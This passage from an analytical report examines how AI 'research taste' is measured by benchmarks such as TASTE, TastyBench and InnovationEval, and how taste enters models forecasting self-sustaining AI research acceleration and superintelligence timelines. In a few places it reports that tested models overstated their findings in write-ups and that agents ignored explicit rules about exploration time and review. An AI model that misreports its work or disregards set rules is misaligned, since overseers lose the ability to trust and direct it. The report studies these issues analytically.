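The human figure comes from unusually clear cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Among confident judgments made after discussion, agreement was 68%. If experienced people disagree this much about which proposals are good, they may also struggle to judge how much better the best researchers' choices are, as the surveys asked them to do.

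These percentages can be converted into the correlation, r, from the earlier example of choosing the best of many candidates. If scores and true values are jointly normal, the chance that the higher-scoring of two random candidates is really better is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.31 between a judge's ratings and the quality of the proposals, and 77% corresponds to about 0.75. When choosing one proposal from 100, a judge with the lower correlation gains about 0.8 standard deviations of quality over a random choice, and a judge with the higher one gains about 1.9. Both correlations are probably too high for ordinary proposals, since TASTE leaves out comparisons between proposals of similar quality.

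The "true values" in TASTE are experts' opinions of proposals that no one carried out. If the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.6 with how well the proposals would turn out, a model that predicted every result perfectly would agree with the experts on only about 70% of random pairs of proposals, and TASTE would count the other 30% as mistakes. Models given examples of the researchers' preferences often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model could raise its score that way without getting better at choosing research.

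Some of the errors look easy to fix. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Removing the prompt improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the work that future models could close the gap with people.

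TASTE also reports that Fable 5 scored 48% when it thought briefly and 60% at its highest effort setting. It improved by a similar amount when it had to score one proposal at a time, and no other model improved in both formats. In a production function, extra thinking is labor, so more labor improved Fable 5's judgment. A lab that gave its AI researchers more chips to think with could therefore choose better experiments without training a better model. The AI Futures Model's taste term does not allow for this. But the other models gained little or nothing reliable from thinking longer, so a lab may need a model with fairly good judgment before extra thinking helps much.

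### Predicting which research will succeed

*TastyBench* compares models' judgment with a later outcome. Its developers treat taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, since a model that picks the right experiment learns more from the same chips. This is the view that researcher quality multiplies the yield of experiment compute, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

The study started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models, all from early 2024 and with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for math, coding or reasoning. It measured how quickly each paper accumulated citations over the first 15 months. A language model extracted each paper's core idea from the abstract, and AI judges compared the ideas in pairs to rank them. A judge's score was the correlation between its ranking and the ranking by citations.

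Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker open models all did poorly with each of the three prompts the developers tried. Giving the judge a summary of 300 to 400 words instead of the core idea didn't help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it could read the full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results. The developers concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste, but did not claim that the models' taste was worse than that of humans, because no people had taken the test.

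Citations are a doubtful measure of what a lab wants from an experiment. They depend on fashion, the authors' fame and how easily others can use a method. The minimum of 20 citations also excludes most failures, so a judge would get little credit for reliably spotting bad ideas. Citations also don't measure how much compute a project needed, so a researcher who found an equally good idea with a tenth of the experiments would get the same score despite having ten times the yield.

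Other studies are more relevant because they check ideas against experimental results. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites three. In one, over 100 researchers in natural language processing compared ideas from people and language models. Another examined the results of carrying out such ideas, and the third had language models predict the results of AI experiments. The commenter took these studies to show that models from about a year earlier, with some fine-tuning or supporting software, were already at roughly the level of a PhD student from a top institution, if not higher.

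This result is much more favorable than those from TASTE and TastyBench, but the tasks differ. Unlike choosing an agenda for safety research, predicting which of two specified methods will score higher on a benchmark has a definite answer and thousands of published comparisons that a model can learn from. A lab needs both skills, but it is easier to save compute with better prediction, because the lab may not need to test both methods if a model can tell which will score higher.

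### Giving models chips to experiment with

Tests in which models run their own experiments come closest to measuring research output. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether a model can invent a machine learning method as good as a recent one from human researchers. The model must never have seen the human method. For the first version, Epoch AI chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization as the method to match, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

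Despite using thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked. Many other human projects from the same period presumably produced little or nothing. A fair comparison would use the average result of human teams with the same budget, including the teams that fail.

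Fable 5 was the best judge of proposals in TASTE, where GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance. Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved several times as much as Fable 5 in InnovationEval. Because there was only one target method, this could easily be luck. It could also mean that ranking proposals and learning through experiments are different skills, an important distinction that a single number for taste would miss.

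Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a conference but not yet published. Each paper's authors then graded the work on their question. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways.

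The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterward. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore and how often to ask for a review. More chips probably would not have helped much, because the agents would have used them to run more experiments in a direction they had chosen too early.

If this pattern is common, better researchers will have a larger advantage when the compute budget is large, because they can keep finding good uses for it. The labor reading predicts this too, but it also implies that hiring more of the weaker researchers would solve the problem, which would not be true of adding copies of an agent that always settles on the same approach. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, in which weaker researchers run out of ideas within their reach, describes this failure better than any of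 the three simple readings.

In August 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect had many models try to improve the same training task without internet access. In its earlier experiments, agents had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they paid too much attention to existing solutions online. Again, none of the models invented a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked all resembled published ones. But the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results.

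These differences are mostly in how much a model learns from an experiment, not in how quickly it can write one, which suggests that quality at least partly multiplies the yield of compute. Labor may also contribute, since a model that checks its code twice before a run, or looks at a noisy result for longer, may just be doing more work.

Models also have trouble with the later steps of research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A lab that let such models decide which results to build on would get less value from the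 experiments it had already run.

Hong's results also suggest that experiments using AI models as stand-ins for researchers of different quality could mismeasure q if they take it from general benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher on the real tasks.

Models do much better when a task provides a clear score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The length of software task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, so it roughly doubled between Kirgis and colleagues' study in July and METR's report in November. Findings about what models cannot do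 may therefore go out of date within months. The contrast between tasks with and without a clear score may last longer, because a model can make up for weak judgment by trying many things if each attempt can be scored reliably with little compute, and near-frontier experiments take too much compute for that.

### What a test of the three readings would take

None of these tests compared strong and weak models at both small and large budgets of experiment compute. Automated research systems have produced better papers with more compute and, in separate comparisons, with better underlying models. Those comparisons cannot show how the better model's advantage changes with compute, so they cannot settle whether researcher quality multiplies labor or the yield of experiment compute.

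TASTE tested several models at several levels of effort, but it varied the compute models used for thinking. Longer time limits wouldn't distinguish the three readings either, because a model that works twice as long on the same chips gets twice the labor and twice the experiment compute. With constant returns, all three readings predict that a better model's advantage stays the same. If the advantage changes with time, the cause must be something the formulas leave out, such as weaker models running out of ideas.

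InnovationEval could become a proper test if Epoch AI varied the compute budget while holding the amount of thinking fixed, but it would need many more runs. Epoch AI could test two models, each at a tenth of the usual budget and at ten times the usual budget. If the better researchers are 38% more productive at today's compute, as in the earlier example, and the logarithm of each run's result has a standard deviation of 0.5, separating the predictions of the labor and compute-yield readings by two standard errors would take about 12 runs per combination of model and budget. Separating either of them from the neutral multiplier would take nearly 50 runs per combination.

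At a usual budget of $3,000 per run, the smaller version would cost about $730,000 and the larger one almost $3 million, nearly all of it for the runs with large budgets. The test would cost less if the difference in quality were bigger than 38% or if the task gave less noisy results.

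## How the choice changes forecasts of acceleration

Until someone runs such a test, forecasters have to choose an interpretation. The choice has little effect on forecasts of the next few doublings of software efficiency, but it can determine whether forecasters predict continued acceleration after that.

### The condition under each reading

In Whitfill and Wu's notation, software improves at the rate

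dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(L, K)^λ,

where θ is a constant and φ is 1−β, so ideas get harder to find when φ is below 1. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software, which is proportional to A^(φ−1) · F^λ. Acceleration sustains itself if this rate keeps rising as A rises. If research effort, F, eventually grows as A^e, that requires φ + λe > 1.

This equation leaves out researcher quality, although Whitfill and Wu mention in a footnote that a software explosion would also be an intelligence explosion if AI intelligence rises without limit as effective training compute grows. This report's own extension, below, lets quality feed back into research. It assumes that researcher quality, q, grows as A^m, where m is the number of times quality doubles each time software efficiency doubles.

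Suppose σ is below 1 and experiment compute is fixed. Under the labor reading, effective labor grows as A^(1+m), but fixed compute still makes research effort level off, so e is 0. Under the compute-yield reading, the scarcer input limits effort, as in the earlier case of small experiments that become more informative, so e is the smaller of m and 1. If quality is a neutral multiplier, it also raises the value of labor, so e is m, with no cap at 1. The table gives the condition for each reading, including cases where labor and compute are not complements.

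| Reading | σ below 1 | σ = 1 | σ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality never changes | φ > 1 | φ + λα > 1 | φ + λ > 1 |
| Labor reading | φ > 1 | φ + λα(1+m) > 1 | φ + λ(1+m) > 1 |
| Compute-yield reading | φ + λ·min(m, 1) > 1 | φ + λ(α + (1−α)m) > 1 | φ + λ·max(m, 1) > 1 |
| Neutral multiplier | φ + λm > 1 | φ + λ(α+m) > 1 | φ + λ(1+m) > 1 |

For example, suppose the inputs are complements, with φ = 0.5 and λ = 1. If m is 0, the sum in the compute-yield condition is 0.5, which is below 1, and once effort has leveled off, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If m is 0.6, the sum is 1.1, and each doubling eventually takes 0.93 times as long as the last. If one of those doublings took a month, all the later ones together would take a little over a year, so the formula, taken literally, reaches infinite efficiency in that time. Under the labor reading,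 the sum stays at 0.5 even if m is 0.6.

If judgment has a limit, m cannot stay constant forever. Suppose the best possible judgment is 20 times as good as today's. With an m of 0.6, researchers would reach that limit once software was about 150 times as efficient as it is today, and growth would then start to slow.

### The first doublings look alike

These conditions describe the long run. The early part of an acceleration depends on labor's current weight in research, and the two readings are hard to tell apart at that stage.

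The next table follows the same example from its start, with α = 0.5, ρ = −0.4 and AI systems doing all the labor. It shows software's growth rate relative to the starting rate. The labor and compute-yield columns use m = 0.6. The neutral column uses m = 0.3, because a neutral gain half as large has the same effect on output at the start.

| Software efficiency, relative to the start | Quality never changes | Labor reading | Neutral multiplier | Compute-yield reading |
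|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| 10 times | 0.77 | 1.07 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 times | 0.15 | 0.17 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

After one doubling, the three readings differ by only a few percent, too little to detect in real data. Under the labor reading, growth peaks at about 1.2 times its starting rate when software is 3.4 times as efficient, then slows. By the time software is 1,000 times as efficient, better researchers have made almost no difference under this reading. Similarly, in the earlier example with 1,000 times today's labor, a tenfold gain in quality added only about 10%. Under the neutral multiplier, growth stays above its starting rate for much longer, but it eventually slows too because φ + λm is only 0.8.

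All three columns begin with an acceleration, so we could not tell which reading is right just from seeing AI progress speed up. Cunningham and colleagues note that in their own model, acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not do so later. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

### The taste-only singularity

The condition for the neutral multiplier, φ + λm > 1, is the condition for what *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls a taste-only singularity, in which AI does all the research, coding labor and compute stay fixed, and better research taste alone makes each doubling of the research speedup faster than the last. Since λ is 1 in the AI Futures Model, the condition simplifies to m > β, which means that taste has to double more times per doubling of effective compute than the difficulty of finding ideas does.

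The time each doubling takes follows from the same two numbers. Taste doubles once for every 1/m doublings of software, while the growth rate changes as A^(m−β). Each doubling of taste therefore takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. In Lifland's median case from December 2025, m is about 0.25 and β is 0.315, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. Because both parameters are uncertain, 38% of the simulations with Lifland's values do have a taste-only singularity. In 17% of them, the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

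The next table compares that result with each forecaster's August 2026 values from the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assuming β is still 0.315 for all of them.

| Forecaster | m | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

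Modest disagreements about the taste slope thus put the forecasters on opposite sides of the line. Halstead reported that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on research-taste tasks with checkable answers, a preliminary finding from a P-Zero Research evaluation that was still unpublished in August. Those tasks require a narrower skill than judging research proposals, the task models were given in TASTE.

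The position of taste in the formula affects forecasts at least as much as the slope does. The three readings require different amounts of underlying quality to reproduce the December figure of 3.7 for a top researcher at today's inputs. The table below uses the throughput formula, with its compute ceiling of about 20, and assumes that AI moves up the human scale at the December rate.

| What the top researcher's judgment multiplies | Quality needed for a 3.7-fold advantage | Research effort eventually grows as | Keeps accelerating if β = 0.315? |
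|---|---|---|---|
| Coding labor | About 6,900 | A^0 | No |
| Throughput as a whole | 3.7 | A^0.25 | No |
| Yield of experiment compute | About 30 | A^0.42 | Yes |

The last row assumes that AI coding labor grows along with software, because labor would otherwise become the bottleneck. It also extrapolates a survey about people to AI systems far outside the human range, so the exponent of 0.42 is not a forecast. Still, with the same survey answer and the same rate of AI improvement, the acceleration fades in two rows and lasts in the third.

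### From automated coding to superintelligence

The group's headline forecasts are for the time between an Automated Coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, and artificial superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives Lifland's December probabilities both as the model calculated them and after adjustments for what the model leaves out.

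| Time from Automated Coder to superintelligence | Model | After adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | 5 years | 2 years |

Kokotajlo's adjusted median was 1.5 years. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before the August revision, Lifland kept the median of two years but put the 80th percentile at ten years or a little more. One would expect such a long tail if the outcome depends on which side of a threshold the true parameters fall on.

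Lifland also said that the most important parameter for a fast explosion is how quickly taste improves as AI's general capabilities grow. A commenter who studied the model's sensitivity analysis reached a similar conclusion about the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. But several other parameters could stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including the compute ceiling and how much a tenfold cut in compute would slow research.

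A taste-only singularity is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick transition. Many simulations without one still reach superintelligence soon, because the chip supply grows in the model and coding automation keeps helping. In the discussion of the model, one commenter changed an assumption about how fast coding ability improves and found that the transition took over four years instead of 2.7. A developer attributed the difference mainly to chips and little to taste, because the change delayed the Automated Coder until a time when compute grows more slowly in the model.

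Lifland's adjustments are also mostly unrelated to the question of taste. The largest is for AI systems that speed up hardware design and production, which would relax the compute limit however researcher quality is modeled.

Forecasts of when the transition starts have moved too. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had brought Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. With Halstead's parameters, the August version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead lowered this to 60% to allow for unknown problems. Halstead's other manual adjustments included a 25% chance that an unknown bottleneck makes the transition to top-expert level take at least six months.

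All the August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company choosing to slow down. They therefore estimate when the milestones will become technically feasible rather than when they will occur.

### A forecast without a taste term

Thomas Kwa of METR built a much simpler model, with eight parameters in place of the AI Futures Model's 33. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Kwa treats early research taste as part of the planning that goes into coding and ignores later, superhuman taste. With some letters changed, the equation is

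dA/dt = (H / (1−f))^a · C^c · A^(1−β),

where H is the number of human researchers, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is compute, and a and c are constants. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks doubles the labor on each of the rest. More capable AI raises f and nothing else.

Kwa's model uses a version of the labor reading, but without the usual compute ceiling, because it combines labor and compute in a Cobb–Douglas function. Kwa chose that function partly for simplicity. The ratio of effective labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period the model covers, so the exact degree of substitution between the two has little effect on the results.

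Kwa points out that growth in A cannot sustain its own acceleration in this model. As automation nears 100%, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as A^(−v), where v measures how quickly better software leads to more automation. Research effort then grows as A^(av), and an explosion would require av to exceed β. In Kwa's ranges, av is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3.

Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Much of this growth comes from increased compute. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, 100 times the labor would multiply research output by 2.6, while 100 times the compute would multiply it by 24. Kwa assumes that compute will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly.

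In Kwa's model, labor's share of output barely affects the median date at which AI automates research. Automation multiplies labor and new data centers multiply compute, so a forecaster can shift weight from one to the other without losing much growth. For the same reason, the choice between the two readings should matter less while chips are plentiful. It would matter more in a software intelligence explosion, where the stock of chips stays fixed. Kwa accordingly presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate research, and says progress afterward could be much faster if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

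### A threshold in units of capability

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask, in their September 2026 paper, how much research effort has to rise with each improvement in AI for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

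- the return to research, or how many percent software efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research inputs
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index
- the number of points gained when software efficiency grows by a factor of e, about 2.7.

They use 1 for the first number because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data on many models suggests about 6.5 for the third. The second therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each point must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

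To see how close the world is to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no speedup at the start of this period and a fourfold speedup at the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold speedup.

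Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speedup, and a gain in engineers' productivity raises total research effort by less because labor is only one input. But the effect per point appears to be growing, so the newest models could have a much larger effect than the average over the whole period. The result therefore doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

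The 15% threshold itself is compatible with any reading, because it counts every gain in research effort, whatever the cause. The labor reading enters when Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to estimate that gain from spending. They multiply the number of AI researchers by a quality term, so that the gain per point equals

γ · (share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers),

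where γ measures how much one more point is worth compared with running more copies. Older studies imply a γ of between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, AI researchers would have to take up more than half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 0.15, no share would be enough.

The compute-yield reading adds a second term, the gain in yield per point multiplied by experiment compute's share of spending. Suppose AI researchers take 10% of spending and experiments 60%. With a γ of 0.3, better AI labor contributes 3% per point. The yield of experiments would then have to rise by about 21% per point to make up the rest. That would be hard to achieve but possible at current spending shares, whereas the labor term alone could not reach 15%. Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work.

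### Why the forecasts disagree

The choice between the readings does not fully explain which models produce explosions. The AI Futures Model has a taste multiplier and often produces them, while the other two models treat better AI as more labor and do not. But Tadepalli's model, which also treats AI as labor and has no limit from experiment compute, produces an explosion in 49% of simulations.

The models also differ greatly in β, which is unrelated to researcher quality. The AI Futures Model's median is 0.315, whereas Kwa's range runs from 0.3 to 1. If Kwa's model had a neutral taste term with Lifland's December growth rate, research effort would eventually grow as A^0.32 at the middle of Kwa's other ranges. That would be just enough to sustain acceleration with a β of 0.315, but only half of what is needed with a β of 0.65, the midpoint of Kwa's range. Adding taste to Kwa's model would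 therefore not be enough to reproduce the AI Futures Model's explosions.

The same is true of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. It uses a return to research of 1, which is a rough estimate from uncertain growth rates. In the AI Futures Model, with the ceiling of 20 used above, 1% more labor and compute raises throughput by about 0.6%, and dividing by a β of 0.315 gives a return of about 1.9. That return would lower the threshold from 15% per point to about 8%. The 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated from the engineers' reports would then slightly exceed the threshold, even with no change in how researcher quality enters the formula.
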